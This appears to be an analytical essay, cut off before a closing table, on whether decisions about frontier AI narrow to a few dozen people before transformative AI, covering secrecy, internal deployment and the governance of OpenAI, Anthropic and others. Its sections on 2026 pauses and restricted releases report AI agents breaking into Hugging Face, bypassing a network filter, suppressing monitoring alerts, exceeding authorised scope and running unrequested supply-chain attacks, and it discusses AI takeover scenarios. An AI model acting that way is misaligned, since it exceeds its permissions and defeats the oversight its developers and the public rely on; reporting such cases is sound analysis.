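# Whether Decisions over Frontier AI Narrow to Very Few People Shortly Before Transformative AI

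## The claim and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers expect one of these companies to reach transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some also expect that in the last months before this happens, at most a few dozen people will make the most important decisions: company heads, a few of their staff and a few officials.

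Daniel Kokotajlo made this claim in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

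Kokotajlo argues that, by default, the company that gets there keeps quiet about it for some months. The leadership, the security staff and a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company know what the system can do. He guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing of it. He expects leaders to lengthen this disclosure gap, because publicity would bring a backlash, spur on competitors and perhaps get the project shut down. Meanwhile, they use the system inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. They use it mainly for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce their successors. This also means fewer humans need to know about the system.

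A few dozen people must then make the system trustworthy and work out whether it is. A similarly small group, company leaders and selected people from the US executive branch, reads their reports and decides which worries to act on and which remedies are too burdensome.

Kokotajlo argues that the company's leaders would let officials in to protect themselves against whistleblowers. If they hide the project from the president and an employee reveals it, the White House may become alarmed and shut it down. If they have already told the president and asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, he will see the same employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks this reasoning holds even for leaders who mean harm, so the presence of officials is not very reassuring.

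He expects this to end badly, most likely with a broadly superhuman system that has goals its makers did not intend and that the small group wrongly believes to be safe. If the group is right about safety, its members will have a system that could help them take over the government or avoid trial for reckless decisions they made along the way. He is not confident in any of this.

### Which premises can fail

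The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies keep their newest systems secret.
2. Automated AI research lets them manage with fewer staff.
3. Progress runs faster than outsiders can react.
4. Governments join the project instead of checking it.
5. So very few people make the key decisions.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises would be a mistake, because several of them have the same effect, which is to shut outsiders out of a decision. To change a decision, someone outside the inner group has to know about it while it is still open, and must have either legal power or leverage over the people making it. Leverage here means the ability to withhold something the decision-makers need or to harm their interests. Anyone who doesn't know in time, or who has neither legal power nor leverage, is shut out.

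Decisions could therefore narrow to very few people even if secrecy fails. Lawmakers who learn of a new system in March can do little if it has helped build its successor by June and their bill doesn't come to a vote until the following year. Kokotajlo concedes a similar point. He wants companies to publish their internal test scores and safety arguments, but expects that even then the "same tiny group of biased people" would decide, only with more voices in the conversation around them. He also says secrecy could fail outright if a company had to train its system on millions of live customer interactions, which would be hard to hide.

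The conclusion can also hold if the staffing premise fails. A company that still depends on thousands of engineers has to keep their support, but engineers who do not know what other teams are building will find it hard to object. The conclusion does not depend on officials joining in either, because the group is even smaller if they stay ignorant. It would fail if the government were independent of the group and had its own information and the power to refuse.

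The claim depends more on speed than on any other premise, because most secrets do not survive several years of leaks, lawsuits and elections. Leading AI companies take the prospect of rapid progress seriously and, according to a July 2026 statement that Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in his newsletter, "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Even with slow progress, decisions might still be left to a few people if everyone else had no legal power to intervene or chose not to use it.

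The claim can therefore survive the loss of any single premise. But it would fail if even one group, whether employees, lawmakers, courts, investors or customers, knew in time, had the power to say no and was willing to use it.

### The key decisions

The key decisions are whether to train, use internally, release, pause or share a frontier system, who may use it, and what goals and limits it gets. Several examples below come from Kokotajlo's list of what he imagined the small group would face.

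| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Train | Retrain a model so that staff can follow its reasoning, at a cost in months, money and performance |
| Use internally | Let the security team use an unreleased model to work out which employees are leaking |
| Release | Sell a finished model now, or hold it back for more safety tests |
| Pause | Stop a training run for two months because the model has begun to cheat and hide it |
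| Share | Give ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to a model still in internal use |
| Who may use it | Grant or refuse the military's request for help in winning the next war |
| Goals and limits | Settle whom the model obeys if the government and the company's leaders disagree |

Different people can control different decisions. A law might give an agency a say over release and leave internal use entirely to the chief executive. The public can see a release but may never hear about a decision on internal use or on whom the model obeys, so the claim applies most strongly to those two decisions.

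### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

Suppose a company's board has the right to block any training run, but the directors know only what the chief executive tells them about the new model. She tells them that the safety tests went well, and they approve. They would also have approved if she had left out a worrying result, so she makes the decision even though the board has the final say.

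*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory around this split. Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over it, which in their theory depends on who has the information. For example, if the directors learn the facts for themselves in one case out of ten and otherwise ratify what the chief executive brings them, they have formal authority over all ten decisions but real authority over only one.

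Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that determine how much real authority subordinates have. A director with forty pages to read by morning will rely on whoever wrote the summary. Overload and urgency would both be common at a company in the middle of automated AI research.

The same reasoning applies one level down, where it casts doubt on the idea that a chief executive alone is in charge. She knows what a few researchers tell her about the model, and they may come to rely on software. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects large parts of AI development to become very hard for people to follow before long, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Developers would then need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. Some of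 the real authority might end up with programs that nobody at the company can check.

### How few is very few

Kokotajlo's figure is a few dozen people. A group of that size can still split into factions, and there is a fair chance that someone will leak. Fewer than 25 is a stricter threshold, at which the whole group fits in one meeting room and 13 people are enough for a majority. A committee of about ten needs six votes and could perhaps decide in an afternoon, while one person can decide without anyone else's agreement.

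That last case has been rare, because leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could let a leader do without these people.

A head count also needs a rule about whom to count. A reasonable rule is to count a person only if the decision would have gone differently had they refused. This excludes advisers who can be ignored and people who only know about the decision. The count also depends on whether it covers one company or the whole field. Three companies with eight deciders each have 24 in total, which is under the threshold of 25, but three rival groups of eight are very different from 24 people who answer to one another. Small groups already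 run most companies, so the change would be that everyone else loses the ability to influence them.

### What the claim leaves out

Market concentration is a separate matter. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and they attribute over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those figures cover companies, not the number of people who make decisions within them. Key decisions could involve many people at a single dominant company under a strict regulator, but only the founder at each of twenty start-ups.

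The claim is also distinct from the danger that a group seizes the state, which Tom Davidson studies and described in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. His scenarios include secret loyalties within companies and rapid automation of the military. A coup is illegal, but a chief executive and three officials who decide what goals a new system gets may break no law. Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases where a small group gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people and entrenches the result. Narrow decision-making is at most the first of these stages, though it could make the others easier.

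A third danger, AI systems escaping human control, is more closely linked to the narrowing of decisions, since Kokotajlo fears that a small group will miss the warning signs. Still, the size of the group doesn't settle whether control is lost, since a parliament could lose control of an AI system that a committee of ten could have kept. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and no human, including Donald Trump, can stop them, so the small group would have lost its power too.

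### Why people may not recognise the final months

"The final months" means the year or less just before transformative AI exists. Because the period is defined by when it ends, nobody can be sure they are in it until it is over.

There may be no obvious signal either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi observes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, does not begin at a definite moment. He separates several milestones that people tend to treat as one, such as an AI system gaining a certain ability, humans dropping out of AI research in practice, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could fall weeks or years apart.

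Even people with inside access disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November 2026 that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

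Outsiders also face the disclosure gap, the delay before the public learns of a new capability, which Kokotajlo guesses is three to nine months. If the final months last a year, that delay equals a quarter to three quarters of the period. If they last only six months, a nine-month delay is longer than the whole period.

### When this might happen

Christiano has given some of the earliest dates, and people often quote them without their conditions. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In an interview quoted by Zvi, he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task) within one year at about a third, if developers stay on their current path and do not slow down. He thought the risk of losing control of AI in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He gave even odds of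 an AI takeover only if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, and he said openly that the numbers were not based on a model or comparable past cases.

The AI Futures Project also moved its dates forward after METR's report. All its forecasters now expect an AI system that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Zvi puts the probability of that below 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that outperforms all humans on the job around 2033. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy benchmarks. He points to OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of real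 tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, gives a much later date. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave a median year of 2047.

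The definition behind those years is demanding. The system has to be commercially available and outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If a company built such a system and kept it secret, as Kokotajlo fears, the system would not count until it went on sale. A few months of secrecy cannot account for a gap of two decades, so most of the disagreement must be about the technology. But the same experts seem closer to the others on a different question. Asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, they gave a combined 35% to the top two levels of a ten-point scale, the lower of which stands for technologies on a par with agriculture. The survey also came half a year before METR's report.

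When transformative AI arrives affects who would make the decisions and under what rules. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, most of the decision-makers will be people already in their posts, working under company charters and laws that mostly exist today. If it arrives around 2050, most of those people will have retired, and legislatures will have had more than twenty years to change the rules.

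## Who holds the key decisions at the leading companies now

Whether decisions narrow depends on how many people share in them now. At each of the five leading US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX), a nonprofit, a trust or a few founders have far more say than outside shareholders. This differs somewhat from a typical company, where shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive.

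### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company because it appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, as Gioino reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). The committee can halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

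A few people who do not answer to investors could block a model or replace the whole board. One of them is Christiano, who is not an OpenAI employee but sits on the committee responsible for safety and security across all of OpenAI. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, but presumably he cannot block a model alone. Outsiders cannot see how the committee's members vote.

It is less clear that the Foundation would use its powers against the company's management. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written a paper on these structures with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that chief executive Sam Altman selected the current board. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on that board. To block a training run through the Foundation, a director who had approved it at the company would have to reverse his own decision. Fried thinks these directors are legally about as free to act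 as the ones who dismissed Altman in 2023, but he doubts that they will do "anything crazy" in the near future.

OpenAI would have to go back to the attorneys general to change the arrangement. Fried would not be surprised to see it do so if the Foundation's control made it hard to go public at a good price. State officials therefore have some say over who oversees OpenAI, but they don't decide whether it trains a particular model.

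### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form is not enough, because it lets directors consider the public's interests without making them answer to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

One of the five seats is empty. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

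The trustees can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. To remove Amodei, the trustees would have to appoint directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to act.

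In early October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of those four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors had no majority of votes until the trustees filled the vacancy.

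Sources disagree about what else the trust can do. According to a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), it can stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). That seems hard to reconcile with a general power to halt training runs.

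### What the listing changes at Anthropic

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026. It plans five classes of shares, which split votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' own holdings | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
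| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The new Class F share lets the co-founders decide almost everything that goes to a shareholder vote, including electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting their 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that the co-founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their shares. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

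Each of the seven co-founders gets one vote on how to use the Class F share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so any four can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, their votes follow the split among Class A holders, which is the only case in which the public would decide. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Popular AI points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three trustees and four founders could pick the entire board.

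The rules for ending the trust are less clear. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's investors can change it without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Fried calls this a kill switch and approves of it. He expects trustees to back down when investors strongly object, because the trustees want to keep their posts. But loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent before its special share can become an ordinary one. The mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not made public.

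The listing may also have changed who can end the trust. If the agreement counts votes as an ordinary shareholder meeting would, the founders' 50.1% lets them block any supermajority, so they could veto an attempt to end the trust and investors could no longer threaten the trustees on their own. If it counts votes by class or by money invested, investors may still be able to make that threat. Outsiders can't tell how votes are counted, and it matters a good deal for whether the trustees could hold out in a dispute.

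*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written some time before the listing, argues more broadly that the trust has a hard job because it exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and that a badly drafted agreement could leave it helpless even if nobody intended that. This seems right, but it is a reason to publish the agreement, not evidence that the trust is weak.

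### Google, Meta and xAI

Founders control the other companies more directly. According to annual filings from 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, held about 61% of the company's votes. His shares have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. The directors have the formal power to dismiss him, but he has enough votes to replace them.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through similar shares, but neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai has that job, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory. If Page and Brin agreed, they could force out Pichai or Hassabis. But the two executives know far more about the models and probably make most of the day-to-day decisions.

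SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in the hands of its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The report contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven people share the founders' vote. These seven may not disagree often, though, because they have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group.

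Multiple classes of stock are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures that Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are more unusual. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given outside guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

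### Who can stop a training run or a release

The power to elect directors gives only indirect control over operational decisions, such as whether to stop a training run. The companies' published safety frameworks are more informative than their charters about who makes those decisions.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to go ahead, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions before its 2026 rewrite, gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee. Google's and Meta's 2025 frameworks leave approval to internal councils and senior managers.

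In practice, executives decide first and anyone else has to overrule them afterwards. The power to overrule them is a safeguard if the overseers hear about the decision in time and understand it. At Anthropic, the directors best placed to do so are Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They were the only two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

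The companies can rewrite these frameworks themselves. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Executives also have wide freedom to set their models' goals and limits. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The newsletter Obsolete quotes Amodei as telling Patel in February that representative governments could have input into it, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". Anthropic had earlier worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans help draft a version of the constitution, but Obsolete objects that the company alone decided whether and how to use their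 answers. Because Anthropic could have ignored those answers, the consultation did not increase the number of people making the decision.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The best evidence on how these formal powers hold up in a crisis comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors controlled the company outright. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave no details. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day.

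They were entitled to do all of this, and investors had no vote. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no board seat and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they replaced Mira Murati, interim chief executive since Friday, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

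On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of some 770 employees signed at first, and more than 700 had signed within a day. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, though he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

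Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement under which Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

The directors never lost their formal authority. Nobody outvoted them, and no court ordered them to step down. They gave way because a company without staff would have been worth very little to the mission or to anyone else. Aghion and Tirole tie real authority to information, but the directors presumably knew better than the staff why they had dismissed Altman, and it did not help them. The employees prevailed because they could withhold their work, and Microsoft's offer meant they could do so without losing their salaries.

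Investors seem to have had less leverage on their own, since a weekend of pressure from them had no visible effect. But their influence is hard to separate from that of the employees, whose threat to leave was believable because Microsoft, an investor, had the money and computers to hire them all.

Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared most about safety and several leading safety researchers have left. He and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors announced, against the wishes of the parent company, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

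Two cases are too few to show that guardians always lose, but they are a reason to be less confident that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a model for long if management, staff and investors all wanted to release it. The committee would probably find it easier if some staff supported it.

OpenAI's employees got their way in November 2023, but employees at AI companies can't necessarily stop every decision they dislike. OpenAI's staff were defending a popular chief executive, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. Opposing a chief executive over a risky training run would be much harder, since it would split the staff and might cost them money. The 2023 threat also worked only because OpenAI could not build its models without its staff, and that may change if AI systems take over much of the research.

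### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

In 2026 several developers stopped or delayed work on their own models. It is surprisingly hard to find out who made those decisions, even though information about what was paused is easy to find.

OpenAI paused some of its training after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

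A broader pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when that condition is met.

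On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

It is not publicly clear who at OpenAI made these decisions. Altman may have made them alone or on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee may have asked for them, approved them or only heard about them later. If the committee forced a pause against Altman's wishes, that would show that a body outside management can stop a training run, whereas if he chose to pause and told the committee afterwards, it would only confirm that he can.

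Anthropic's pause raises the same problem on a smaller scale. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so pausing them was a decision about training rather than release. It is not publicly known whether Amodei consulted the trustees or the board's safety and risk committee.

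Meta is the simplest case. In mid-September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In the same remarks he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. His staff may well have persuaded him to delay, but he had enough voting power to overrule them.

As far as is publicly known, none of the three companies has released a vote count, minutes or the arguments of anyone who disagreed, so it is impossible to say whether five people or fifty shaped each decision. No outsider had to approve the pauses, and apparently none has to approve ending them. The White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies accepted outside auditors, is voluntary.

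These decisions count against the most cynical view of company leaders, because the companies accepted delays that cost money and let competitors catch up. But a small group still makes the decisions, and even if it has decided well so far, it can change its mind.

### How much narrower decisions could get

Both Altman and Amodei say they do not want a few people to control AI. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears* that Altman worries a handful of companies or people will end up in control and nobody else will have a say. Amodei told CBS in September that he would accept "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but that it "would be the work of years" (quoted in Obsolete). He has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the technology could arrive long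 before joint governance does, while the present decision-makers are still in charge.

Few people hold the key decisions at the leading companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders, five trustees and five non-founder directors would total 17 people even if every seat were filled. That is already below the stricter threshold of 25, and most of the 17 do not take part in daily decisions. At Meta, one person can win any ordinary shareholder vote. Formal authority over frontier AI could therefore hardly narrow much further at either company in the final months before transformative AI.

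Influence could change much more for people who have no formal authority. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive, though they had no right to choose who held the job. A chief executive still has to worry that researchers might leave, that a large investor might help them go, or that someone will tell the press why a release has slipped. As long as that is true, many more people can influence key decisions than the charters suggest, so board size is a poor guide to whether decisions have narrowed to fewer people.

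## How secrecy about unreleased systems limits who can take part

The public usually hears of a frontier model when its developer releases it, but by then staff may have been using it for weeks or months. During that time, the developer decides what the model is allowed to do on the developer's systems and how much research to hand over to it. Customers, journalists and lawmakers can't object to these decisions if they haven't heard of them.

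### Who drops out at each step

While a model is in training, many people inside the company know about it. Outsiders may guess that a large run is under way, but they cannot say what the model will be able to do, so they have little to discuss.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the next stage, internal deployment. Customers and outside researchers cannot take part at this stage because they have nothing to buy or test. Regulators cannot either if their powers begin only when a product reaches the market.

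The company may then give only certain teams access to the model, to prevent theft or to keep competitors from learning about it. This excludes most employees. They may know the model's code name, but a safety researcher without access can't check a manager's claim that it behaves well. Stix and colleagues also describe a narrower arrangement in which only the company's leaders, possibly excluding the board, have access. In the most extreme case, only other AI systems use the model, and very few people could tell outsiders anything about it.

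Finally, the company describes the model to outsiders, usually in a system card, which sets out the model's abilities and test results. It normally publishes the card on release, after it has made its decisions about internal use. If it never releases the model, it may never publish a card. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, plans no product before superintelligence, so all its earlier systems may stay in-house.

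### Why companies might keep their best systems to themselves

Stix and most of her co-authors wrote for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expect companies to use more of their best systems only in-house. A model that can do AI research may be worth more doing that research in-house than sold as a product, since it could take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access would also let competitors learn from the model. If whoever builds AGI first takes most of the market, holding the model back could be more profitable.

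AI companies haven't withheld their strongest models on a large scale so far. OpenAI and Anthropic released several very strong models in 2026, and they need the revenue to pay for computing power. But the incentive to withhold models may become strong only once models can do most of the research by themselves, so today's releases are weak evidence about the final months before transformative AI.

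The absence of outsiders matters more if in-house systems are more dangerous than the ones on sale, and Stix and colleagues think they could be. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes public models refuse harmful requests. An internal model might also have permission to change the code that trains or monitors its successor. And a company has less reason to make a model reliable if customers will never use it.

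Much of this was conjecture in 2025, by the primer's own account, but some evidence has appeared since. According to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

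### Whether older laws cover internal use

Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU laws and think many of them could treat using an AI system in-house as "deploying" it. Several US bills count anyone who operates a system "for internal use" as a deployer, and Colorado's AI Act defines deploying as using. The EU's AI Act applies to "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use.

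This reading is plausible, but even if it is correct, the rules would reveal less than one might hope. Most of the American texts were only bills, and Virginia's governor vetoed one that had passed. Many of the duties also concern discrimination. Under a bill in Washington State, for example, a developer could have been penalized for using an AI tool that assigned work unfairly among its own engineers, but that would not show whether the tool could help build a weapon.

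A different difficulty with the EU law is that it exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A company that uses a new model mainly for AI research could claim this exemption. Stix and colleagues argue that their interpretation of the law is compatible with the exemption, but a company with good lawyers would presumably contest that.

### How long the disclosure gap lasts

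Kokotajlo's figure of three to nine months, in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, was a guess, and he listed no cases to support it. The older cases that Stix and colleagues collected fit it fairly well. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI took longer with Voice Engine, a speech model it finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024.

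The gaps visible in 2026 are shorter. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version in late February, about six weeks before Anthropic announced the model in April. METR tested an early version in March, so a few outsiders may have known before the public did.

OpenAI warned the public about a possible dangerous capability in GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The rollout began on 3 September, so outsiders had almost four weeks' notice, although staff must have had the model for some time before the warning.

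Three months therefore looks too long as a minimum for models that companies intend to sell. But outsiders can only measure a gap after it has ended, so any list of cases omits systems that are still secret and is biased towards short gaps. Competition may also have shortened recent gaps, because a company with a rival a few weeks behind has a reason to announce its model quickly. It would lose that reason if it pulled far ahead. Even a six-week gap could matter a great deal if the model speeds up research enough.

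### Releases that only a few can use

A company can also announce a model but let very few people use it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions.

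There are good reasons for such limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The Next Web reported the result in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), so the public learned of the danger despite the restriction. But OpenAI decides who can repeat the test, and most outside researchers cannot.

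In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects to this "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who may do research on the best models. He describes an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. The researchers could protest because they had found out about the policy, which would have been much harder if the same restriction had applied to a model used only inside the company.

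### What the 2026 incidents show about delay

Delays in reporting accidents are easier to measure because the victims often have their own records. The table gives the date a company discovered an incident separately from the date it told anyone.

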